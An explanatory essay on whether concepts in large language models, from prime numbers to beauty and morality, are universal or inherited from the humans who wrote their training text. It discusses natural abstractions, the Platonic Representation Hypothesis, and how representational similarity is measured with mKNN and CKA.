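# Universal and Inherited Concepts in AI Models Trained on Human Writing: Mathematics, Beauty and Morality

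## What would it mean for a model's concept to be universal or inherited?

A large language model is a computer system that learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing. These systems now do mathematics, comment on poems and answer moral questions, using concepts such as prime number, symmetry or cruelty. The concepts formed during training, without anyone programming them in by hand, and researchers disagree about where they come from. A concept is universal if very different learners would reach it from very different data, because it reflects structure in the world or in logic. It is inherited if the model has it because the people who wrote the text had it.

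A concept can be common to all of humanity and still be inherited. People share one kind of body and brain, so they might all agree on something that a differently built learner would never come up with. Species-wide concepts are shared by all or nearly all human groups, while culture-specific concepts belong to some societies, languages or periods. Both kinds count as inherited when a model picks them up from text.

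### How a language model learns

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". During pretraining, developers feed the model passages from a training corpus, the body of text it learns from, and compare each prediction with the word that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that word slightly more probable. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developers pretrained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

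Predicting the next word well often requires knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give several sentences with the last word missing, among them "The square root of 4 is" and "The professor said that". Completing the first takes arithmetic. In the second, the next word may well be "he", and a model trained on many such sentences can learn to associate professors with men. Pretraining scores both predictions only by which word came next, so nothing in it separates a fact about numbers from a habit of the people who wrote the text.

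Before making a prediction, the model turns the input text into long lists of numbers. The pattern of numbers that stands for a given input is its representation. A representation in the form of a list is called an embedding, and researchers can compare inputs by measuring the distances between their embeddings. Words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. For example, "hard" and "difficult" both appear near "decision" and "steep hill", so a learner can work out that they mean much the same thing without seeing a definition. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such representations with a reverse dictionary task, giving a model a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asking for the word. One model, LLaMA3-70B, found the exact word about 80 percent of the time after one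 worked example and about 89 percent after 24. The researchers could then record the model's representation of each concept and measure which concepts were close together.

Another common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's representations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. If a probe can correctly classify numbers as even or odd from their representations, the information is there in an accessible form, but the model may not use it when it answers.

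In post-training, which follows the first pass over the corpus, developers use examples, ratings or written principles to shape how the model answers. In instruction tuning, for example, they show it hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions with suitable replies. Text prediction still makes up most of training, as *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) points out, and post-training depends on a large enough base from that earlier stage.

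### Five places a concept can come from

Take two claims about numbers: 13 is prime, and 1,000 is round. Thirteen pebbles will not form a rectangle, other than a single line, however one arranges them. That is what it means for 13 to be prime, and notation does not enter into it. Roundness is different, as the same two numbers show in other bases (letters stand for digits above nine):

| Base | Thirteen | One thousand |
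|---|---|---|
| ten | 13 | 1000 |
| two | 1101 | 1111101000 |
| eight | 15 | 1750 |
| twelve | 11 | 6B4 |
| thirteen | 10 | 5BC |

In base thirteen, thirteen is written "10", which looks round, but it is still prime. One thousand is written "5BC" and no longer looks round.

Primality is therefore a clear candidate for the first source, the structure of the world or of logic. Any learner that can count and divide will get the same answer if it asks whether a number is prime. This claim doesn't require numbers to exist apart from minds, which philosophers dispute.

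A second source is the shared human body and brain. When red and green light are mixed, people see the same yellow as they do from light of a single intermediate wavelength. A spectrometer can tell the two apart, but the human eye, with its three types of colour receptor, cannot. A model whose corpus contains the sentence "red and green light make yellow" has learned something about human eyes.

The habit of always calling a professor "he" comes from a third source, a particular culture or period. A Finnish corpus would not show this habit, because Finnish uses one pronoun for both men and women.

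The fourth source is the way developers built the model. Most tokenisers, the components that cut text into tokens, store "17" and "17" with a space in front as separate entries. Ansari (2026) warns in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that models give the two very different probabilities, so a researcher who scores only one gets a plausible but wrong picture of how the model treats the number. Because this difference comes from the model's construction, we can learn nothing about seventeen from it and very little about people.

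Ansari's main experiment isolates the fifth source, post-training. Ansari asked 18 lines of openly available models for a random integer between 1 and some maximum, and computed the exact probability of each answer instead of counting samples. With a maximum of 100, models straight from pretraining typically gave the multiples of 10 from 10 to 90 0.92 times the probability they would have under a uniform choice, while instruction-tuned models gave them almost no probability.

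Many concepts come from more than one of these sources. Ten fingers probably explain why so many societies count in tens, but Babylonian astronomers counted in sixties and Maya scribes in twenties. The body alone therefore doesn't explain why 1,000 seems like a round number.

Even a trivial habit can be hard to trace to its source. People asked to name a digit choose 7 most often. In figures that Ansari cites from Kubovy and Psotka, 28.4 percent of 1,770 people did so. Most tuned models also favour 7 when the range is 1 to 10, and *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) attributes such choices to human preferences that the models pass on. This explanation fits the preference for 7 but fits the models' other choices less well. In Ansari's data, models avoid round numbers only after tuning, and that habit is not part of Kubovy and Psotka's account of human choices. They thought that people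 avoid endpoints and even numbers in order to seem spontaneous. Tuned models also have different favourites on longer ranges. With a maximum of 30, one Gemma model had no preference for 17 before tuning and was nearly certain to choose it afterwards, while a small Qwen model that had leaned towards 17 switched almost entirely to 15.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, switched another Qwen model's answer from 17 to 15 by changing a single internal value. Finding a value that controls the choice doesn't explain how the model developed the preference, and they leave open where in training it arose.

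### Conventions, priorities and judgments

"Inherited" also covers several kinds of thing, which call for different tests. The simplest is a convention for writing something down, such as the digits "13" or the comma in 1,000, where a German writer puts a full stop. Conventions can affect a model's decisions. *One Size Fits None* (2026) tested models' investment advice and found that, without web search, between 89 and 100 percent of the portfolio percentages they recommended were multiples of 5, where an even spread would give 20 percent. *CBEval* (2024) found the same preference in the grades that models gave to student essays, with 65 out of 100 the most common mark. The preference comes from base ten and the human habit of rounding in it, not from anything about markets or essays.

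These models tend to give round numbers, while Ansari's tend to avoid them. Perhaps a round number seems like a sensible estimate in one setting but not random enough in the other. This is a conjecture, since the studies used different models.

People also pass on a sense of what is worth naming and writing about. The number 13 is prime whether or not anyone notices, but people have to care about primality before they name it or write about it. Han and Siu (2008), in *On the Myth of an Ancient Chinese Theorem About Primality*, hold that prime numbers were completely foreign to ancient Chinese mathematics and arrived only in the early eighteenth century, through an encyclopedia that the Kangxi Emperor commissioned. According to Zong, in *The Journey of Euclid's Elements to China*, Chinese readers had only the first six books of the *Elements* until 1857, and the books on number theory come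 after those. *The concept of primes* (2009) instead traces the Chinese concept back to about 500 BC, before Euclid.

Both sides accept that ancient Chinese mathematicians could find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, by essentially the method that Western textbooks call Euclid's. If Han and Siu are right, generations of skilled calculators worked with divisibility every day without singling out prime numbers, which would mean that interest in primes was not universal, even though the arithmetic was.

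Some concepts would be unlikely to occur to a learner without the human purpose behind them. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a pawn in chess, since seeing a piece of wood as a pawn is useful only once the game exists.

Finally, a model may inherit a judgment, that is, what people call true, beautiful or right. Han and Siu describe a false one. In 1869 Alexander Wylie, a printer with the London Missionary Society, published a test for primes by the Chinese mathematician Li Shanlan. In modern notation, the test was that $n$ is prime exactly when it divides $2^n - 2$. Thirteen passes, since $2^{13} - 2 = 8190 = 13 \times 630$. But $341 = 11 \times 31$ also passes, although it is not prime. (Since $2^{10} = 1024 = 3 \times 341 + 1$, dividing $2^{340}$ by 341 leaves remainder 1, and dividing $2^{341}$ by 341 leaves remainder 2.) Li left the test out of his 1872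 book. Hua Hengfang, who regarded Li as his mentor, missed the correction and printed the test as valid in 1882.

A model that learned from Hua's book could inherit the mistake, but anyone with patience can expose it by doing the calculation for 341. No agreed calculation can test the claim that a proof is elegant or that a punishment is cruel. This makes it much harder to distinguish judgments about beauty and morality that people merely handed on from those that any careful thinker would reach.

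### Representing a view and expressing it

A corpus contains many authors who disagree with one another. A model needs information about three different codes of conduct to predict the next line of a Stoic letter, a Victorian sermon and a duelling manual. The same model can explain when a gentleman of 1800 had to issue a challenge and also advise an insulted user to wait until the next day before responding. The first answer shows that the model represents the duelling code, while the second expresses a different code as the model's own advice.

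This separation is unavoidable because of how prompts work. Jurafsky and Martin describe the answer to a prompt as conditional generation, meaning that the model produces words that are probable given the text so far. If that text changes, another author's opinion may become the probable continuation. So "the model's view" can only mean something like the answer it gives when the prompt does not ask it to speak for anyone else, and post-training is meant to shape such default answers.

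Representation and expression also have to be measured differently. A probe can show that a model represents a moral code, while a questionnaire records what the model expresses. Results from one do not carry over to the other. Huang and Liu's number task provides a small example. On a new prompt, an edit at the same internal site still shifted the probabilities, but every answer they tested remained 17, so the answers alone would not have revealed the edit's effect.

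*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises a related worry about systems that answer questions about what they know. Such a system might be a "direct translator", which reports what is in its own model of the world, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would say. The two give the same answer wherever people are right.

### One species wrote the text

Nearly all the text available for training was written by humans, and the models that now add to it learned from human writing. Researchers use the term "convergence" when separately trained models form similar representations or give similar judgments. The central difficulty is that, because the models share this human source, their convergence has more than one possible explanation.

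Xu and colleagues found that models that did well on the reverse dictionary arranged their concepts in similar ways, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other. Similarity scores from LLaMA3-70B also correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older type of word embedding. Perhaps the world has a structure that good learners find, and people found it earlier. Or perhaps better models are better at reproducing how people divide the world up, whether or not that division is natural. Either explanation would make better models more like each other and more like us, so these results don't show which is right.

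*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) leans towards the first reading. On its account, communities that talk about a shared world have encoded much of its conceptual structure in their different languages, and language models have begun to pick up the same structure. The paper attributes this shared structure to common ways in which people deal with each other and with the world, rather than to universal properties of language itself, so its account does not separate the influence of the world from that of the human body.

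The training text is also selective. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes language as a record of the small fraction of people's knowledge about the world that is worth sharing. People decided what was worth sharing, so their sense of what matters shaped the corpus before any model was trained on it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that there are many ways to divide reality into concepts. If so, a model trained only on this selection has little opportunity to learn the ways that people's writing leaves out.

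Suppose ten models agree that 13 is prime and that cruelty to children is wrong. We can prove the first claim without relying on the models' agreement. Their agreement on the second might reflect something any social creature would have to work out, the human experience of pain, or the morals of the societies that wrote most of the training text. It might also come from similar model designs, or from developers who rewarded the same answers. An eleventh model trained on the same text with the same methods would add little evidence.

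## Why might any learner arrive at the same concepts, and why might it not?

We might learn more from an argument about learning in general than from agreement between models that share a human source. If every learner, whatever its data, faces constraints that leave only one workable concept of number or of a physical object, then that concept is universal, and we would know this without comparing models. One early argument of this kind was about extraterrestrials.

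### Minsky's aliens

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that people could converse with intelligent aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He admitted that his arguments were very weak.

Minsky's economics argument is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs symbols for things, causes and goals to manage those resources. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features ($2^{50}$). He points out that a learner that never grouped features into objects would never see the same thing twice, and so could not learn from experience. This is a convincing argument that a learner has to group features somehow, but a bat and a botanist could both do that and end up with very different objects.

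Minsky's sparseness principle is meant to explain why different learners would arrive at some of the same concepts. It holds that when simple processes produce similar results, the results are usually identical. A short list of rules can have an enormous number of consequences, but there are few short lists. If someone changes one consequence slightly, probably no short list of rules produces the altered version.

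Minsky tested the idea with his student Daniel Bobrow on Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols by following a finite list of rules. They went through the possible machines in order, starting with the smallest. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most soon repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky regarded this as counting, and concluded that a mind searching through simple processes would find counting long before it found any rival.

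The natural numbers are built by adding one, addition is repeated counting, and multiplication is repeated addition, so 13 is prime for any learner that gets as far as multiplication. But a machine that lengthens a string has no concept of addition, let alone of primes, which even the skilled calculators of ancient China may never have singled out. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that any learner with arithmetic has our arithmetic than that every learner will develop it.

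The result also depends on the kind of machine. Turing's machines write symbols on a tape one at a time, which makes it easy to lengthen a string, and another way of listing programs might put something else first. Minsky may also have dismissed the looping machines too quickly. A machine that cycles through seven states is counting the days of the week. He considers such systems himself: if 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would be zero and 4 plus 5 would be 3. He thinks they are useless for keeping track of real things, yet people keep track of hours and weekdays this way. So at least one system similar to ordinary arithmetic is also simple, contrary to his thesis that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or unthinkably complicated. This only partly weakens his argument, because counting in cycles has equally rigid rules, and a learner that found both systems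 would have the same two that we have.

Minsky did not expect sparseness to apply everywhere, because complicated things can vary in many ways and nothing forces two minds to choose the same version. He also warned that introspection is a bad guide to which concepts are simple. Standing on two feet seems easy only because we don't notice the complex brain machinery that does it.

### Natural abstractions

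John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, looks for common concepts in the physical world instead of in the space of programs. Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. To predict how a gas will affect the rest of an engine, one needs its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth divides his hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far from it. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

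The claims need separate evidence. In a follow-up experiment, Wentworth generated a random network of variables that influence one another and took two distant regions of 110 variables each. Between 3 and 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts, captured the relationship between the regions. This supports the claim about small summaries, at least for this kind of network, but it cannot support the claim about human concepts because people have no everyday concepts for parts of a random network.

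The claim that different architectures converge is also hard to establish because it concerns what happens inside a learner, and two systems can make exactly the same predictions with different internal workings. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one such system is certain to have a translation in the other.

Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that the agent infers instead of observing it directly. A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies the mediation condition if it accounts for everything the observations have in common, so that they are independent once we know $\Lambda$:

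$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

It satisfies the redundancy condition if either observation is enough to work it out:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent. An approximate example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it in any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in another.

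Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. The proof is short in the exact case. Given the value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. By redundancy, these two quantities are always equal. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

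The converse is also true. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two contain the same information.

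### A biased coin

Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 500 flips and $X_2$ the last 500. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, each half will contain about 300 heads, typically give or take 11. The bias is approximately redundant because someone could estimate it at roughly 60 percent from either half alone. It also satisfies mediation. Seeing 300 heads in the first half gives someone who doesn't know the bias good reason to expect about 300 in the second, but it doesn't improve the prediction of someone who already knows the bias.

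Redundancy is only approximate here, because the two halves will rarely give exactly the same estimate of the bias. If Alice rounds the estimates to the nearest tenth, they will match more often, but the rounded figure leaves out some of the information the two halves share.

The theorem allows for such errors by measuring how many bits of uncertainty about the latent remain. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, in which an observer called Carol records only whether heads or tails came up more often. They assume every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone who sees only the second batch then has 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about Carol's result for the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result. Translation works in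 only one direction here, since "mostly heads" is consistent with a bias of either 55 or 95 percent.

The coin is a favourable example, and natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires the two observations to share some quantity perfectly and to be independent in every other respect. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* notes that nobody yet knows which environments and agents produce many of them. The coin's bias is also not a function of the flips, because coins with different biases can produce the same results. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate latent of this random kind exists, one that is a function of the observations exists too. They withdrew the proof in an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* because it had a fatal flaw, and the question is still open.

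The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions matters even more. According to *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, small differences between their predictions can sometimes make the theorem fail badly, though the agents could in principle settle them by experiment. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. A person who has handled coins and a model that has read about them might meet neither requirement.

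Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists, not that a learner will use a natural latent. Bob could remember every flip instead. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to prefer natural latents because no smaller summary accounts for the connection between the observations. This is plausible, but it is an additional assumption about how learners work.

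### Pressures on large networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for artificial neural networks. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. Its evidence includes measurements of similarity between networks, and it also describes three pressures that would make networks converge.

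Training on many tasks pushes networks towards the same representations. Each task rules out some representations, so a network that must do well at a thousand tasks has fewer options than one that must do well at ten. Greater capacity also favours convergence, because if a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, whereas two small networks might settle on different approximations. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, even when they are large enough to fit it in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias towards simplicity grows with size.

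They support the hypothesis with a proof about an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together from those drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such learner gives observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ embeddings $f(x_a)$ and $f(x_b)$ whose inner product is

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

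where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur near each other and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Replacing each picture with its description changes none of these probabilities. A learner that sees only pictures and a learner that sees only descriptions therefore give the same pair of events the same similarity, up to the constant.

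Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Touch conveys the shape of an object but not its colour, and no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They suggest that in such cases representations will align only as far as the inputs share information.

The argument from many tasks is more awkward for language models, because their tasks come from human text. More tasks of this kind push models towards the same human habits as well as the same facts. Huh and colleagues accept a similar point, since they expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less but reflect them more accurately. If the "reality" that a model converges on is the process that generated its data, then for a language model it includes the people who wrote the text.

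Their colour example has the same difficulty. They arranged colours by how often colour words occur together in text, and separately by how often colours occur together in photographs. Both arrangements roughly matched human perception. But both sources were already adapted to human vision, because people wrote the text and digital cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes.

Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. Either factor could make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

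### Why green and not grue?

Minsky and Huh and colleagues both rely on simplicity, which raises the question of what standard to judge it by. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour, grue. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", although the two claims imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

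Grue seems more complicated because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for that person the definition of "green" mentions a date.

Goodman thought we are right to prefer "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions, whereas nobody has used "grue". If that were the whole explanation, a model would inherit its preference for green over grue from its corpus.

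A better reply is that a grue detector needs more parts than a green one. A green detector needs a light sensor, while a grue detector also needs a clock and a record of what people have already examined. A grue-speaker may describe the green detector as changing its behaviour on the chosen date, but would still need a clock to build the grue detector. A learner with limited resources would therefore need more of them to detect grue, whatever language it speaks.

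This rules out grue and similar concepts, but it leaves more than one possible set of colours. Many human languages have one word that covers both green and blue, and a detector for that category doesn't need a clock either.

### Translation and reference

W. V. O. Quine raised a different problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and pointing at a rabbit does not show which. Quine argued that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do and still conflict with each other, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

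Wentworth and Lorell cite related work by Quine, but their theorem doesn't resolve this problem. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its undetached parts. Variables for "rabbit here" and "rabbit part here" therefore always contain the same information, and the theorem treats them as equivalent. This may be good enough for the question of universal concepts. Two learners that always identify rabbits on the same occasions have divided the world in the same way, even if one's word refers to rabbits and the other's to rabbit parts.

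Similarity between two networks' representations does not establish what those representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to the work of Huh and colleagues. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs and also for horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Finding the same pattern of activity in a second network would not settle which. Landau and Keren recommend examining how the rest of the system uses the state, because a state that has a function can fail to perform it.

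The way babies learn words supports Wentworth and Lorell's view. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all its possible meanings before they hear it. Minsky would say that babies and adults both arrive at the simplest candidate meaning first. But babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, so a species-wide concept would explain their success equally well.

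### Needs and senses

Wentworth accepts that a creature's concepts depend on its circumstances. His example, in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island that never encounters snow and so never uses the concept. An alien that observed Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree.

His defence is that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but there is no continuous range of slightly different tree-like concepts. The world determines which concepts are available, and the creature's values determine which of them it adopts.

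One commenter doubted this and suggested that concepts would shift gradually with small changes in values, senses or training. The reply was an analogy with clustering algorithms. Given the same data, different algorithms may find two, three or six clusters and disagree slightly at the edges, but they don't find every grouping in between. This is a reasonable reply about translation, but it also implies that equally competent learners can settle on different numbers of clusters, in which case there is no single set of concepts that every learner reaches.

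A commenter in the same discussion gives an example from human navigation, taken from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage between two islands by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators found maps drawn from above extremely hard to understand. Both groups had human brains and the same sea to cross, but their tools gave them different spatial concepts.

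Differences between the senses may matter less, at least for some properties. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise shapes by looking at them. Huh and colleagues cite research on children who gained sight in this way and quickly learned to do so after some visual experience. Shape is available to both sight and touch, so if we take the two senses as $X_1$ and $X_2$, it comes close to satisfying the redundancy condition. Colour does not satisfy it, because it is available only to sight. This is a reason to expect very different creatures to share the concept of a sphere but not the concept of yellow.

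### Could a conceptual scheme be wholly alien?

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson doubted that it makes sense to speak of minds whose concepts have nothing in common with ours. He argued that we can recognise an activity as language only if we can interpret it, and that interpreting it requires us to assume the speakers are right about a great deal by our own standards. When a critic suggests that stones and storms might be intelligent in their own way, Minsky similarly replies that it makes no sense to call them intelligent if nobody can say how their intelligence resembles ours.

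Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand much of what other adults think about, but those thoughts would still exist. Presumably some beings could likewise have thoughts that we cannot understand.

Machines weaken Davidson's argument in another way. We can check whether a system predicts the weather or wins at chess without translating anything inside it, so we could have good evidence that it is competent even if its internal categories matched none of our words. His test also doesn't help with language models. They are easy to interpret because they learned from our sentences, so interpreting them is no evidence that a learner without those sentences would think as we do.

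### From trees to justice

The case for convergence is strongest for elementary arithmetic, where the rules allow almost no variation, and for medium-sized physical objects, which can be detected through several senses and from many places. Convergence is less certain for more advanced theory, since an alien mathematician could agree with us that 13 is prime and still work on structures we have never thought of. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that highly capable systems will keep recognisable concepts of dogs and tables but replace our mathematical and physical ones, much as people have replaced ancient Greek physics without changing their idea of a dog. This is compatible with Minsky's view because he limits it to relatively early stages of mental development.

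The argument needs a further premise to cover beauty and morality. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* says that a learner can recover a human concept from the world only if the concept depends mostly on the thing it describes, and not on the evolutionary or cultural history of the people who use it. The commenter finds this more plausible for trees than for justice. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, may favour certain arrangements among creatures that have to cooperate, but human ideas of justice probably also depend on social instincts that evolution could have shaped differently.

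Morality might be universal if cooperation has so few stable forms that any social learner would discover them. This argument would apply only to learners that depend on one another, unlike Minsky's counting machines. Morality might also be universal if there are moral facts that a careful reasoner could detect whatever its instincts, but evolutionary debunking arguments challenge that premise.

Every capable model could have a concept of justice and still have inherited it from people. Wentworth agrees that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural when influential agents use it, because others need it to predict what those agents will do. Any learner that observes human courts for long enough will need some concept of justice, even if justice exists only because people invented it. The learner could use that concept to predict verdicts without caring whether they were just.

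For beauty, the missing premise might be that learning itself produces a preference for patterns. A learner with limited memory benefits from short descriptions, so it might come to favour symmetry or a proof that replaces twenty cases with one. Someone would still have to show that this preference amounts to finding the proof beautiful. The preference also would not explain why people find some faces more beautiful than others that are equally symmetrical.

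## Do separately trained networks form the same representations?

Huh and colleagues supported their hypothesis with measurements as well as arguments, and in 2026 several groups disputed what those measurements show. The numbers in two networks' representations can't be compared directly. A vision model might turn a photograph into 768 numbers and a language model might turn its caption into 4,096, with no particular connection between the first number in each list. Researchers therefore compare relations between items. If a vision model represents photographs of a wolf and a husky similarly, they check whether a language model also represents the two captions similarly.

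### Two measures of similarity

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) measures how far two models agree on which items are neighbours. Take $n$ items, such as captioned photographs. For each item $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to it in model A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the $k$ closest in model B. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share:

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

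The invented example below has five items and $k = 2$. Each embedding is a single number, so the distance between two items is the difference between their numbers.

| Item | Vision model | Language model | Two nearest (vision) | Two nearest (language) | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 3 | husky, poodle | poodle, husky | 2 of 2 |
| Husky | 1 | 0 | wolf, poodle | poodle, wolf | 2 of 2 |
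| Poodle | 4 | 1 | sheep, husky | husky, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Sheep | 6 | 7 | poodle, husky | wolf, poodle | 1 of 2 |
| Sofa | 12 | 20 | sheep, poodle | sheep, wolf | 1 of 2 |

The woolly poodle is closest to the sheep in the vision model and to the husky in the language model. Overall, the lists share 7 of 10 neighbours, so mKNN is 0.7.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because pairing the photographs with captions at random would give an average score of 2/4, or 0.5. Under random pairing, each neighbour in one model has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being on the other model's list, since that list contains $k$ of the $n-1$ other items. With $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, which is roughly one shared neighbour for every ten photographs.

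Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items and takes account of how similar they are. For each model, one shifts the embeddings so that their average is zero and then makes a table of the inner products between them. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the tables are proportional. When each embedding is a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, which is 0.85 in the example. If the language model placed the sofa at 200 instead of 20, every list of neighbours would stay the same, so mKNN would still be 0.7, but CKA would fall to 0.77.

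### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training images and objective. They grouped the models by how many of 19 image classification tasks each could solve, then used mKNN to compare the models' representations of 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another than those of models that solved fewer.

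Their best-known result compares vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to the vision models and only the captions to the language models. A network processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own representation, and nobody knew in advance which layers would match. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues therefore computed mKNN with $k = 10$ for every combination of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher with the vision models, and better vision models also scored higher with the language models. The highest scores came from CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together.

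Even so, no score was above 0.16. That is about 16 times the chance level, but the two models still share fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or a real disagreement.

They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred mKNN partly because CKA also counts the similarity of unrelated things, and it may not matter exactly how unlike an orange and Bill Gates are. This is a fair reason for testing which things belong together, but a weaker one for testing a hypothesis about a shared statistical model of reality, since such a model would include the large distances too.

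### Width, depth and shuffled captions

Larger networks can also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two such reasons.

One is width, the number of values $d$ in each embedding. Two sets of random embeddings have a CKA above zero, because more dimensions allow more accidental matches. This chance level grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 for the models in the comparison of images and captions. The chance level of mKNN doesn't depend on $d$.

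Depth can also raise the best score by chance, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. A model with 12 layers and one with 24 have 288 pairs, while two models with 48 layers have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 288. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with artificial "models" made of random numbers. The best CKA score rose as they added layers.

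Their correction, null calibration, estimates what the whole procedure would produce if the models had nothing in common. It shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, recomputes the score for every combination of layers and keeps the highest. After repeating this many times, it sets a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

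$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s$ is the score for the correct captions. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect similarity remains 1.

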